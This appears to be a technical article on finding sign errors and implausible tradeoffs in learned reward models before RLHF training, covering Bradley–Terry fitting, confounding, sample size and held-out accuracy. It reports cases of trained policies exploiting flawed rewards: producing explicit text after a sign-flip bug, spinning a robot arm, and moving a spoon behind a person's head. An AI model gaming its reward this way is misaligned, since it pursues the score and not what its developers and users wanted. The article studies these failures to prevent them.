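# Detecting sign errors and implausible tradeoffs in learned reward models before deployment

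## What a learned reward model is, and the two errors to look for

A reward model is a function, fitted to human judgements, that assigns a number to each outcome or response. Engineers build one when they want behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a rule, such as considerate driving or a good summary. They then train a second system, the policy, to choose actions or write text that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the reward model mistakenly gives bad behaviour a high score, the policy learns to behave that way.

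When a program can check an answer, for example by running code against tests, developers of language models use that program to compute the reward. They use learned reward models for much of the rest. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open language model, describes rule-based checkers that score logic, instruction following and code, and a separate reward model for tasks without a checkable answer. This model is trained on pairs of responses and compares each new response with a fixed reference. *GLM-5* (2026) describes training that combines rules with two kinds of model-based reward, because some qualities can't be expressed as deterministic rules.

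### From comparisons to a number

A reward model is learned from comparisons in which a person sees two drives, or two answers to the same question, and picks the better one. Asking for scores directly works less well. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, first tried ratings from 1 to 10, but found that two good labellers often used the scale differently and that scores drifted as the policy's output changed.

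The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options. If they are equal, the predicted chance that A is chosen is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by assuming that a person perceives each option's reward plus a random error and chooses the option with the larger total. The formula holds exactly if the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve.

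Fitting means searching for the function r under which the recorded choices were most probable. In practice the computer minimises a loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log P(chosen option preferred to rejected option)

If the model scores the option the person preferred 2 points above the other, the loss for that pair is about 0.13, but if it scores that option 2 points below, the loss is about 2.13. Ziegler's team showed labellers four options at a time and used the four-way version of the formula, which works on the same principle.

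In driving and robotics, a short list of measured attributes often describes an outcome, and the reward can be a weighted sum of them, r = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. If x₁ is the number of collisions, then w₁ is the change in reward for one more collision. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted preference between options A and B then depends only on w·(x_A − x_B), so any attribute with the same value in both drops out. A thousand comparisons between collision-free drives therefore contain no information about the weight on collisions. Confounding, where an attribute varies together with whatever actually drives the choices, is another problem.

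Text does not come with a ready-made list of features, so developers usually take a pretrained language model and add a reward head, a last layer that turns the network's internal activations into one number. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) recounts that InstructGPT and HH-RLHF, two influential projects of 2022, both did this. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier built their reward model on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, whose final layer holds 1,280 activations for each token (a word or piece of a word). According to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reconstructs that code, the program joins the prompt and response into one text, computes a score at every token, and keeps only the last score. The head is a linear model, r = w·h + b, where h stands for the activations. Nobody chose what the entries of h measure, so no single weight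 in the head can be read as the penalty for a false statement without further work on the head.

### What comparisons leave open

The formula depends only on the difference r(A) − r(B), so adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt does not change the fit, however many comparisons there are. Labellers compare responses to the same prompt, so this constant can be different for each prompt. Zeng and colleagues note that the best-fitting reward becomes unique only once someone fixes the score of a reference response.

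Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change the best policy under the usual training objective. That policy writes a response y to a prompt x with probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), where π_ref is the language model before this stage and β sets the penalty for drifting away from π_ref. The constant cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one. But the constant can differ between prompts, so a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another does not show that the first response is better. Any check therefore has to compare scores within a prompt.

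Drives and robot motions unfold over many steps, which makes the freedom larger. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed that two things remain undetermined even after unlimited comparisons of all possible trajectories that begin in a start state, made by people choosing with Bradley–Terry noise. The first is the reward for transitions the system can never reach in that environment, which can take any value. The second is potential shaping, which assigns each state s a number Φ(s), equal for all start states, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. When the discounted rewards are summed along a trajectory, the intermediate terms cancel and the total shifts by −Φ(start). If every comparison pairs two trajectories from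 the same start, Φ can differ between start states. The preferred behaviour stays the same, but the reward for a single step can change sign. A negative reward on one sensible step is therefore weak evidence of an error in such a model, and comparing whole outcomes is safer.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step can reverse the best policy in a task that ends on reaching a goal. With a reward of −1 per step, the best policy reaches the goal as quickly as possible; with +1 per step, it avoids the goal and keeps collecting reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) examines the case where people compare segments of equal length. The constant adds the same amount to both segments, so both rewards fit the comparisons equally well. Comparing segments of different lengths would distinguish the two rewards, as would fixing the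 reward after the end at zero and including those steps in the comparisons.

The overall size of the weights is also a poor guide, so a weight of −50 on collisions means little until one knows the other weights. In the Bradley–Terry model, doubling every weight makes the predicted choices more consistent but doesn't change how the options are ranked. The scale therefore largely reflects how consistently the labellers chose. Developers also rescale rewards for convenience. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, normalized theirs to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

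If changes in two attributes leave the reward the same, then w₁Δx₁ + w₂Δx₂ = 0, so Δx₂/Δx₁ = −w₁/w₂. This ratio is the exchange rate, the change in one attribute that offsets a one-unit increase in another. It stays the same when both weights are multiplied by the same positive number. It needs to be stated with its units, because a weight per kilometre is a thousand times the equivalent weight per metre. Knox and colleagues set the exchange rates by hand in the delivery game they built for their experiments. The penalty is 1 for a step on plain road, 2 for a step on brick, and 50 for hitting a sheep, which also ends the trip. Hitting a sheep therefore carries the same penalty as fifty steps on plain road.

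Consistent answers do not guarantee that a learned model recovers such rates. In another example from Skalse and colleagues, a policy can stay safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble with even odds of winning some amount or losing 10. People who never make mistakes will always rank the win above safety and safety above the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But the gamble is better than safety on average at 11 and not at 9. Skalse and colleagues point out that some inconsistency in the labels helps, because if the noise has the assumed form, how often people disagree indicates how far apart the rewards are.

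### Sign errors and implausible tradeoffs

A reward model has a sign error when its reward rises with an attribute that should lower it, or falls with one that should raise it. Suppose a car's reward model has two attributes, minutes saved and collisions. If the fitted weight on collisions is +0.3, a trip with a crash scores higher than an equally long trip without one. A model that scores text has the same error if its reward rises when someone inserts a false statement into an otherwise unchanged answer.

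A reward model can have every sign right and still make an implausible tradeoff. Suppose the car's weights are +0.5 per minute saved and −2 per collision. Both signs are correct, but four saved minutes offset a collision, so a trip that saves five minutes by hitting something scores half a point higher than a slower trip without a collision. Similarly, if a reward for text drops by 0.6 for each factual error and rises by 0.2 for each extra hundred words, three hundred words of padding offset one error.

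The two definitions depend on different human judgements. Calling something a sign error requires agreement on whether more of an attribute is better or worse, which is easy for collisions and hard for length, since a longer answer is sometimes better and sometimes worse. Calling a tradeoff implausible requires a judgement that the people concerned would reject its exchange rate. They may not all choose the same rate, but many rates, such as four minutes for one crash, fall outside anything they would accept. Unlike a linear model, which has one weight per attribute for all cases, a neural model can make either error in some cases and not others. For example, its reward can fall with factual errors in answers about history and rise with them in answers about medicine.

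### Errors from the data and errors in the code

Both faults can come from the comparisons or from the assumptions used to interpret them. Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with assumptions using two clips of driving. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the impact. In the second, a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip. The usual method assumes that they judge each clip by the sum of the rewards within it, and the scrape is the only harm that occurs in either clip. If the clips are otherwise similar, the fitted model can match this preference only by treating scrapes as good.

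An example from real labels comes from the 2019 OpenAI project, where labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. The model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source. OpenAI's announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), reports that the researchers disagreed with the labellers and found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They suspected that labellers in a hurry checked for copying because it is quick to check. The reward model had fitted its data, but the data gave too much weight to copying.

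The other failure in that project was a bug. The task was to continue a passage of fiction in a positive and happy tone, and the training code combined two terms:

R = r(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x))

The full reward R combines the learned reward r with a penalty that grows as the policy π drifts from the original language model ρ, which keeps the text natural. A refactor, which should reorganise code without changing its behaviour, flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues write that this would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The most natural reading is that the first flip reversed the whole of R, which by itself would have rewarded the policy for leaving normal language, and that the second flip undid this for the penalty. The policy then in effect maximised −r(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)). The ideal solution to that objective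 is the original language model with its probabilities shifted towards the text that the reward model scores lowest.

The reward model scored sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text lowest because labellers had been told to treat it as strongly negative, even if its tone was cheerful. The policy quickly learned to continue every passage, however innocent, with fluent, explicit text of the kind that people had rated worst.

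Nobody noticed until training had ended, because the researchers were asleep while it ran. An automatic alarm probably would have had trouble catching the fault too, because the text stayed close to ordinary language and a program that maximises the wrong quantity can still show a normal-looking, rising curve. OpenAI suggested a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the line, so that a labeller who saw something wrong could halt the run.

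A bug of this kind reverses every preference at once, whereas a learned sign error may reverse only one attribute. The bug can also be outside the reward model. The 2019 model could have ranked cheerful and explicit passages correctly when tested on its own, while the training code reversed the sign of its scores. Catching that requires running a cheerful passage and an explicit one through the full training code and checking the rewards that reach the optimiser.

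## How small or confounded datasets produce wrong weights

Most wrong weights can arise even when the fitting program works as intended. For example, it can give collisions a positive weight because the comparisons contain too little information about them, or because collisions occurred alongside something people wanted.

### Counting informative pairs

Suppose the true weight on collisions is −1, and people compare trips that are identical except that one has a collision. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each person picks the trip with the collision with probability 1/(1 + e), or 26.9%. The formula leaves room for haste and misreading, so one such choice does not show that the person likes collisions. If a dataset contains five of these pairs, the best-fitting weight is positive whenever three or more of the five choices go to the collision:

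P(wrong sign) = 10·(0.269)³·(0.731)² + 5·(0.269)⁴·(0.731) + (0.269)⁵ ≈ 12%

Adding 995 comparisons between trips with equal numbers of collisions does not change this figure, because collisions cancel in all of them. A reward model trained on all 1,000 comparisons can therefore estimate the value of a saved minute precisely and still have a one-in-eight chance of rewarding collisions. The relevant sample size is the number of informative pairs, meaning comparisons whose two options differ in the attribute under study. The table gives the chance of a wrong sign for a strong and a weak preference, using odd numbers of pairs to avoid ties.

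| Informative pairs | True weight −1 | True weight −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 41% |
| 15 | 2.7% | 35% |
| 25 | 0.7% | 31% |
| 101 | below 0.001% | 16% |

Serious harms are rare, so few pairs tend to be informative about them. If one trip in 400 has a collision, 1,000 randomly drawn pairs contain about five in which the number of collisions differs. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) limited poor runs to 10% of the recorded data in their experiments, reasoning that where failures are costly, the available recordings will mostly show successes.

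Five pairs are also too few to estimate the size of the weight reliably. If one person in five picks the collision, the best-fitting weight is −1.39, and if two do, it is −0.41. Suppose the rest of the data correctly put the weight on a saved minute at +0.05. One collision should then offset 20 saved minutes, but in the fitted model it offsets 28 if one person picks the collision and 8 if two do. In another 21% of such datasets, nobody picks the collision. The best-fitting weight is then minus infinity, so the weight that training produces depends on the penalty for large weights or on when training stopped.

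### Type S and type M errors

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call an estimate with the wrong sign a type S error and an estimate of the wrong size a type M error. The type S error rate is the probability that a statistically significant result has the wrong sign. The exaggeration ratio, which measures type M error, is the average factor by which statistically significant results overstate the true effect.

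The risk of a wrong sign and the amount of exaggeration both depend on how many standard errors the true effect is from zero. At 2.8 standard errors, a study has 80% power (an 80% chance of a significant result). About one in a million significant results then has the wrong sign, and significant results overstate the effect by 12% on average. At one standard error, power is only 17%. By Gelman and Carlin's calculations, exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and wrong signs become a problem when it is below about 10%.

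For pairs that differ by one unit of a single attribute, the standard error of the weight is roughly

SE ≈ 1 / √(n·p·(1 − p))

where n is the number of informative pairs and p is the chance of picking the option with more of the attribute. Five pairs and p = 0.269 give a standard error of about 1.0, so a true collision weight of −1 is just one standard error from zero. Getting to 2.8 takes about 40 informative pairs. For a true weight of −0.2 it takes about 790.

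Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people that had seemed to show that the most attractive parents have more daughters. Girls were 56% of their first children, against 48% for other parents. The standard error of that difference was 3.3 percentage points, while known influences on the sex ratio mostly shift it by less than 2. If the true difference were 0.3 points, even a survey this large would be too small to measure it reliably. A statistically significant result would have roughly a 40% chance of having the wrong sign and would overstate the size of the difference 25-fold on average.

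The 12% in the collision example covers all results, not only significant ones, so it is not a type S error rate in their strict sense. Five pairs cannot produce a significant result at the usual 5% level, since even a unanimous choice has a two-sided p-value of 0.0625. But developers need the unconditional figure, because they do not discard insignificant weights before training a policy. In *More on my paper with John Carlin*, Gelman (2016) says he would not typically use the paper's tools himself, because he does not want to summarise results by their significance.

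*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* is more critical, arguing that testing against a minimum effect is more useful than asking about signs. That approach suits reward models well, because a collision weight of −0.01 has the right sign but would deter almost nothing. A developer should therefore ask whether the data rule out every weight weaker than, say, −0.5.

### When two attributes move together

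More data cures small samples, but it does not cure confounding. Suppose that in every pair, trip A covers 2 km more than trip B and has one more collision. The true weights are +1 per kilometre and −1 per collision, so A's reward is higher by 2 − 1 = 1 and people choose A 73% of the time. However many such comparisons there are, they determine only one equation:

2w₁ + w₂ = 1

where w₁ is the weight per kilometre and w₂ the weight per collision. The true weights (1, −1) satisfy it. So do (0.5, 0), which ignores collisions, and (0, 1), which ignores distance and rewards collisions.

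Fitting programs usually break such ties with a small penalty on the sum of the squared weights. The weights on this line with the smallest sum of squares are +0.4 per kilometre and +0.2 per collision. Their squares sum to 0.2, compared with 2 for the true weights. A program with no penalty reaches the same weights if it starts from zero and adjusts them step by step, because every step is a multiple of (2, 1), the difference between the options.

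The fitted model now rewards collisions, yet its predicted preference for every pair of this kind is still exactly right, at 73%. The error appears only when the attributes don't change together. If two trips are equally long and only one has a collision, people would choose the trip with the collision 27% of the time, but the model predicts 55%. Requiring w₂ to be zero or below would remove the wrong sign, but the smallest fit would then be (0.5, 0), which gives collisions no weight.

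Neural reward models have the same problem with attributes that nobody listed. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) describe a robot arm that should learn to pick up a box large enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, a reward model can reach zero training error by responding to colour. Given a large blue box and a small red one, it may then favour the small one. The researchers propose asking people for a short reason with each choice, such as "because it picks up the large box", to show which attribute mattered.

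In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) state the general requirement in terms of causal inference. Every combination of the attributes that influence people's choices must occur with nonzero probability, a condition they call latent positivity. If two attributes are perfectly correlated, no method can separate their effects from the comparisons alone. If the correlation is strong but imperfect, separating them takes a lot of data.

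If the dataset in the driving example has 990 of the confounded pairs and 10 pairs that differ only in one collision, the standard error of the collision weight is 0.71, exactly what the 10 pairs would give on their own. The other 990 do not reduce it, because any change in w₂ can be offset by a change in w₁ that leaves the predictions for those pairs unchanged.

Chen and colleagues tested imperfect correlations in six small grid-world tasks. They call it reward confusion when a reward model depends on an attribute merely correlated with the one that matters. In three tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and calms when the agent stops. Successful runs go straight to the goal and stop there, so calm water predicts success, even though the water calms wherever the agent stops. In the other tasks, a misleading pattern, such as the goal's usual position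 or the key's usual colour, holds in 90% of the training environments.

With 300 comparisons for the simpler tasks and 600 for the harder ones, standard training sometimes found the right goal and sometimes the wrong one. In one set of 25 runs with different random seeds, 6 failed. Some runs still failed with 900 comparisons, and the results became about as consistent as those of the researchers' own method only at 1,500, ten times the number of preference pairs that method started from. Their method, which chooses the most informative runs to compare and ranks them, failed in 2 of 25 runs, but this is weak evidence of an improvement (p = 0.08). Because results vary between seeds, one good training run does not show that the data were adequate.

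More data helped here because the misleading patterns had exceptions. But *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports robot tasks in which reward models still failed as the amount of data increased.

### Attributes missing from the model

Confounding between two attributes is visible in the data when both are recorded. If one is missing, the fit assigns its effect to the recorded attributes that correlate with it. Suppose people give each collision a weight of −1 and on-time arrival a weight of +2, but the dataset omits arrival times. If the trip with one more collision is always the one that arrives on time, its total advantage is −1 + 2 = +1, and the fitted collision weight is +1 instead of −1.

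A weaker association can also produce a weight with the wrong sign. If the colliding trip is the punctual one in four out of five pairs, and the two trips are equally punctual in the fifth, people choose the colliding trip about 64% of the time and the fitted collision weight is +0.57. A larger dataset only narrows the interval around +0.57. Omitted attributes are therefore harder to notice than small samples, because the wrong weight looks precise.

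The missing attribute can also belong to the labeller. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of a chatbot whose users write the prompts and judge the answers. Medical experts ask about niche topics and like the jargon-filled answers they receive. Other users ask simpler questions and might dislike the same jargon. A reward model fitted without data on who the user was may give jargon itself a positive weight. Assigning prompts to people at random breaks the link between the type of user and the type of prompt. But the two groups still have different preferences, and a single reward function averages them, so it may serve neither group well.

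A missing interaction between attributes can also produce wrong weights. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing. A single weight for conciseness across both tasks would depend largely on how many comparisons came from each.

### Noisy labels and wrong assumptions about choice

Random mistakes by labellers usually shrink a weight without reversing it. If labellers record 10% of choices in the collision example backwards, people appear to pick the collision 32% of the time instead of 27%, and with unlimited data the fitted weight is −0.78 instead of −1. With only five pairs, though, the chance of a wrong sign rises from 12% to 18%.

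Labelling mistakes that affect one attribute more than another distort the learned tradeoffs between them. Suppose half the labellers overlook collisions in the footage and choose at random when trips are otherwise equal. The fitted collision weight is then −0.47, while the weight on distance, which everyone notices, is unaffected. Every sign is correct, but the model penalizes a collision less than half as much as people would want if they had all seen it.

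In their delivery game, Knox and colleagues discarded all data from labellers who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it or who scored poorly on questions about the task, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. This screening is reasonable when the right answer is beyond dispute, as in a game with published rules. If developers screened labellers this way on a contested attribute, they would put their own opinion into the data and make the resulting weight look like a finding about people.

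Carefully given labels can still mislead if the fitting formula misdescribes how people choose. As with the car speeding towards a wall, people judge where a clip is heading as well as what happens in it. Knox and colleagues propose that choices follow regret, which measures how far a clip's decisions fall short of the best available ones. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

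where V is the largest total reward still obtainable from a given state. Consider a task with a reward of −1 per step until the goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both sum to −2, so the usual formula predicts an even split. The regret of the steps towards the goal is 0, and that of the steps away is 4, because each wasted step costs 1 and adds another step to the remaining journey.

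On the 1,812 human preferences, the regret formula had an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. When Knox and colleagues split the preferences into small training sets, models fitted with the regret formula led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted with summed reward. With large training sets, both formulas did well.

Most reward models nonetheless use the summed formula. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show that if people in fact choose by regret, such a model learns an approximation of the advantage function, which scores each action by how much worse it is than the best one. In the delivery game, a step on plain road has a true reward of −1, but its advantage is 0 if it lies on the best route. The fitted score then measures the quality of a decision rather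 than the reward for an event, so the ratio of two such scores does not give the tradeoff between the events.

Treating an advantage function as a reward often leaves behaviour unchanged, since maximising the exact advantage function leads to the same best policies as the true reward. Estimation errors can change those policies. If the scores around some loop sum to more than zero, the best policy circles forever, and if every loop sums to less than zero, the policy heads for an ending even in tasks where it should continue. In simulated grid worlds, treating the function as a reward and taking the highest-scoring action gave different results in 75 of 1,080 runs. The sign of the highest loop total correctly predicted which method would do better in 73 of those 75.

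Developers can also change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues showed some labellers each clip's summed reward or regret and trained others to calculate one of the two. Both interventions moved choices towards the intended formula. Rewording the question had a significant effect only in some settings. Training people in one game still affected their choices in another when it taught summed reward, but not when it taught regret. Even so, untrained people's choices fitted regret better than the choices of people trained on summed reward fitted summed reward. A developer who wants to interpret weights therefore needs a record of what labellers saw and what question they answered.

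These differences matter most for driving, robotics and long dialogues. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most language model training compares single responses, where the formulas are largely the same.

### Shortcuts learned from real preference data

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for these problems in two public datasets of conversations with chatbots. PRISM has about 57,900 preference pairs from 1,400 people, who rated responses from 21 language models. The English part of the Community Alignment dataset has about 137,000 pairs from 770 people, and one model wrote all the responses.

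The researchers trained the same reward model 25 times on different subsets of each dataset, so that each pair was used to train 20 of the models and held out from the other 5. For each pair, they compared the average probability that the two groups of models gave to the person's actual choice. A large gap means the models got the pair right by memorising it. They then measured 84 features of each response, such as length, politeness and refusal, and tested which of these, along with information about the users and conversations, predicted the gap.

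Length worked much like distance in the driving example. On unseen pairs, the reward models favoured longer and more complex responses, even where these were inappropriate. When people had preferred the shorter response, the models tended to get the pair right only if it had been in their training data. Similarly, the models generalised readily to pairs in which people preferred compliance with the user's request, but memorised those in which people preferred a refusal. A reward model can therefore fit its training data well by combining a crude general rule with memorised exceptions. When a policy writes new responses, the model will score them by the crude rule, because the memorised exceptions do not cover them.

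On PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each response. The reward models were not given the language models' names but could learn their styles. When a usually favoured model lost a comparison, the reward models did somewhat worse on pairs they had trained on and much worse on unseen ones. A popular chatbot's style is therefore a confounder in the same sense as the colour of the box.

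On the Community Alignment dataset, the reward models poorly predicted unseen choices by users with at most a secondary education. Almost all these users came from a second round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found that they did not differ from other users in English proficiency or topics. They conclude that the models had memorised an artefact of recruitment. But that round targeted less educated people, so recruitment and education are confounded, and the poor predictions could still reflect a real difference in taste.

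Easy pairs, in which people judged one response far better, were also memorised more than close ones. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this wasteful, since an ideal model would learn general rules for the easy cases and memorise the hard ones. For PRISM, part of the effect may come from their training loss, which required a larger score gap on pairs with a larger difference in ratings. But the Community Alignment models showed the same pattern and were trained without such a term.

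The study used small, 1-billion-parameter reward models and trained them for three passes through the data, although one pass gave the best accuracy. Their accuracy on unseen pairs was 63% on PRISM and 69% on Community Alignment. A partial replication with 3-billion-parameter models gave closely correlated results. The measured features explained 39% of the variation in memorisation on PRISM and 33% on Community Alignment. These are associations, and showing that length itself raises a score would require changing a response's length while keeping the rest the same.

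### Checking the data before trusting a weight

A developer can find many of these problems before fitting the reward model by making a table with one row per comparison and one column per attribute. Each entry is the difference between the two options on that attribute. For text, the columns might include length, headings, refusal phrases, judged factual accuracy, and the model that wrote each response.

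The first check is to count the informative pairs for each attribute, meaning the rows with a nonzero entry in its column. An attribute with no informative pairs gets its weight from the penalty or the starting point, so that weight is not evidence about anyone's preferences. An attribute with only five has the same problem as the collisions above. Separate counts by topic and by labeller are also needed, because 200 informative pairs about factual errors in history answers may include none about medicine, and 40 pairs from one labeller reflect only that person's view.

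The next step is to list the attributes that vary together. The correlation should be measured between differences, because distance and collisions may be unrelated across all trips but still vary together within the pairs chosen for comparison. Ordinary correlation fails here because it first subtracts each column's average. In the driving example every row is (2, 1), so the subtraction leaves only zeros. A better measure is Σ(Δ₁Δ₂) / √(ΣΔ₁²·ΣΔ₂²), where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences in the two attributes. It equals 1 in the driving example and does not depend on which option is listed first. Regressing each column on all the others, without a constant term, also reveals an attribute that several others jointly determine.

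Software can search for attributes that nobody thought to list. *UNMASK* (2026) automatically searched RewardBench 2, a reward model benchmark, for surface features that predict which response is labelled better. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals predicted the label without a single error, with an odds ratio of 161 (1 would mean no association). The label was associated with headers in the factuality questions and with a teacherly opening in the mathematics questions. Such a feature may be harmless, as when a refusal is the right answer, but the data may still not separate what people wanted from the features that accompanied it. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites earlier work that traces reliance on a spurious attribute to how far it leans towards the preferred side on average and how strongly it correlates with the attributes that matter.

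For every correlated pair of attributes, the developer counts the comparisons that help separate their effects. For distance and collisions, these are comparisons in which the longer trip has fewer collisions, or in which only one of the two attributes differs. If only 10 of 1,000 comparisons meet this condition, the collision weight is about as uncertain as if the dataset contained only those 10. The cheapest remedy is usually to collect more of these comparisons.

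It is worth attaching an interval to each weight, or a probability that its sign is wrong, only after that. The bootstrap does this by drawing a new dataset of the same size from the old one, with replacement, refitting the model, and repeating perhaps 1,000 times. The share of refits in which a weight has the wrong sign estimates that probability. If each labeller made many comparisons, the program should draw whole labellers rather than single comparisons, or it will treat one person's habits as independent evidence.

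The order matters because the bootstrap can't detect confounding. On 1,000 of the pairs with 2 km more progress and one more collision, it gives a 95% interval of about +0.17 to +0.23 for the collision weight, although the true weight is −1. Every resampled dataset has the same confounding, and the penalty resolves it the same way each time. A standard error computed without the penalty would be infinite, correctly indicating that these pairs can't determine the collision weight.

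The bootstrap is also misleading for very small samples. If all five people avoid the collision, every resampled set is unanimous too, so the estimated risk of a wrong sign is zero. A Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior on the probability of choosing the collision gives a risk of 1 in 64. If four of the five avoid it, the bootstrap gives 6% and the Bayesian calculation 11%.

The risk of at least one sign error grows with the number of attributes. A model with 20 weights, each with an independent 5% chance of having the wrong sign, has a 64% chance of at least one sign error. A threshold for the chance of a sign error that seems strict for one weight can therefore be lax for the whole model. Attributes that describe serious harms deserve a stricter threshold.

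## Why held-out accuracy misses these errors

Developers usually judge a reward model by its held-out accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons it orders as people did, where those comparisons come from the same distribution as the training data. A wrong weight on an attribute can affect this accuracy only on pairs whose two options differ in that attribute. If the number of collisions differs in 0.5% of test pairs, a bad collision weight can lower accuracy by at most half a percentage point, even if the model gets all of those pairs wrong.

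The actual loss is smaller, because people's choices are noisy. With the earlier example's true collision weight of −1, people avoid the collision in 73% of otherwise equal pairs, so a model with the right sign agrees with them 73% of the time and a model with the wrong sign 27%. Since only 0.5% of test pairs differ in collisions, the sign error lowers overall accuracy by 46% of 0.5%, or 0.23 percentage points. On a test set of 1,000 pairs, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 1.4 points. Comparing the two models pair by pair is more sensitive, but detecting the error reliably still requires about 35 pairs that differ in collisions, and therefore a test set of roughly 7,000 pairs.

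An implausible tradeoff can lower held-out accuracy even less than a sign error. Suppose a reward model weights one collision the same as 4 minutes of travel time, while people would accept a collision only to save at least 50 minutes. If trips differ only in these two attributes, the model misorders a pair only when the trip with one more collision saves between 4 and 50 minutes. Collisions usually make trips longer, so a test set may contain no such pair, in which case the model scores exactly as well as one with a sensible exchange rate.

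Developers can learn more from the same test set by reporting accuracy separately for each attribute's informative pairs, along with the number of those pairs. This doesn't help detect confounding, though, because a test set drawn the same way as the training data is confounded in the same way. The model that rewarded collisions in the earlier example would score as well as the true weights on such a test, no matter how many pairs it contained.

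Errors that are rare in the test set can become common once a policy trains on the reward model. Training favours whatever behaviour scores highest, so if collisions increase the reward, an event that happened in one recorded trip in 400 may happen in every trip the policy makes. The outcomes a policy produces after training form the policy-induced distribution, which differs from the test-set distribution used to measure held-out accuracy.

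### Accurate reward models, failed policies

Jeremy Tien and colleagues tested this systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their main experiments used three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher), bringing a spoonful of food to a person's mouth (Feeding), and scratching a spot on a person's arm (Itching). Each task has a programmed reward, which the researchers treated as the true reward and used to label pairs of recorded runs. They fitted a small neural reward model to these labels, trained a policy on it, and compared that policy with one trained on the true reward.

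The recorded runs came from an expert policy that took random actions between 0% and 100% of the time. Each training set contained every pair among 40, 120 or 324 runs (780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons). The test set contained all 1,770 pairs among 60 other runs.

| Task | Training comparisons | Test accuracy | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 93.9% | 0.040 | 0.827 |
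| Reacher | 7,140 | 96.2% | 0.053 | 0.827 |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 96.6% | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 0.057 | 0.990 |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 96.0% | 0.437 | 0.990 |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itching | 780 | 86.9% | 0.000 | 0.970 |
| Itching | 7,140 | 91.8% | 0.003 | 0.970 |
| Itching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 0.013 | 0.970 |

The reward models scored the failed policies above the successful ones, so poor policy training does not explain these failures. In Feeding, with the largest dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward had a learned reward of 277 and a true reward of −27. The policy trained on the true reward had a learned reward of 124 and a true reward of 129.

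More comparisons helped a lot in Feeding but barely in the other two tasks. One likely reason is that the extra comparisons added few new kinds of behaviour. The number of comparisons grew 67-fold, but the number of runs grew only eightfold, and all the runs came from the same kind of noisy expert. Many test pairs were probably also easy, since they compared nearly expert runs with nearly random ones.

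The error in Feeding came from an input that measured the signed distance between the spoon and the mouth along one axis. It was negative when the spoon was in front of the mouth, zero at the mouth, and positive behind it. The true reward depends on the absolute distance, so it should rise until the spoon reaches the mouth and then fall. But most recorded runs approached from the front, where a higher signed distance always means a closer spoon, and the reward model learned to reward a higher value everywhere. It correctly ranked feeding the person above spilling the food, but it gave an even higher score to moving the spoon behind the person's head. In effect, the model had a sign error only behind the mouth, where the test set had few examples.

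In Reacher, the policy folded the arm and spun it. The reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but its score also rose slightly with the arm's rotation speed, because speed and true reward were slightly correlated in the data. The policy spun the arm much faster than in any recorded run, and at those speeds even a small weight on speed adds a lot of reward. A weight that looks negligible on the training data can therefore dominate a policy's behaviour.

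### What made the failures worse

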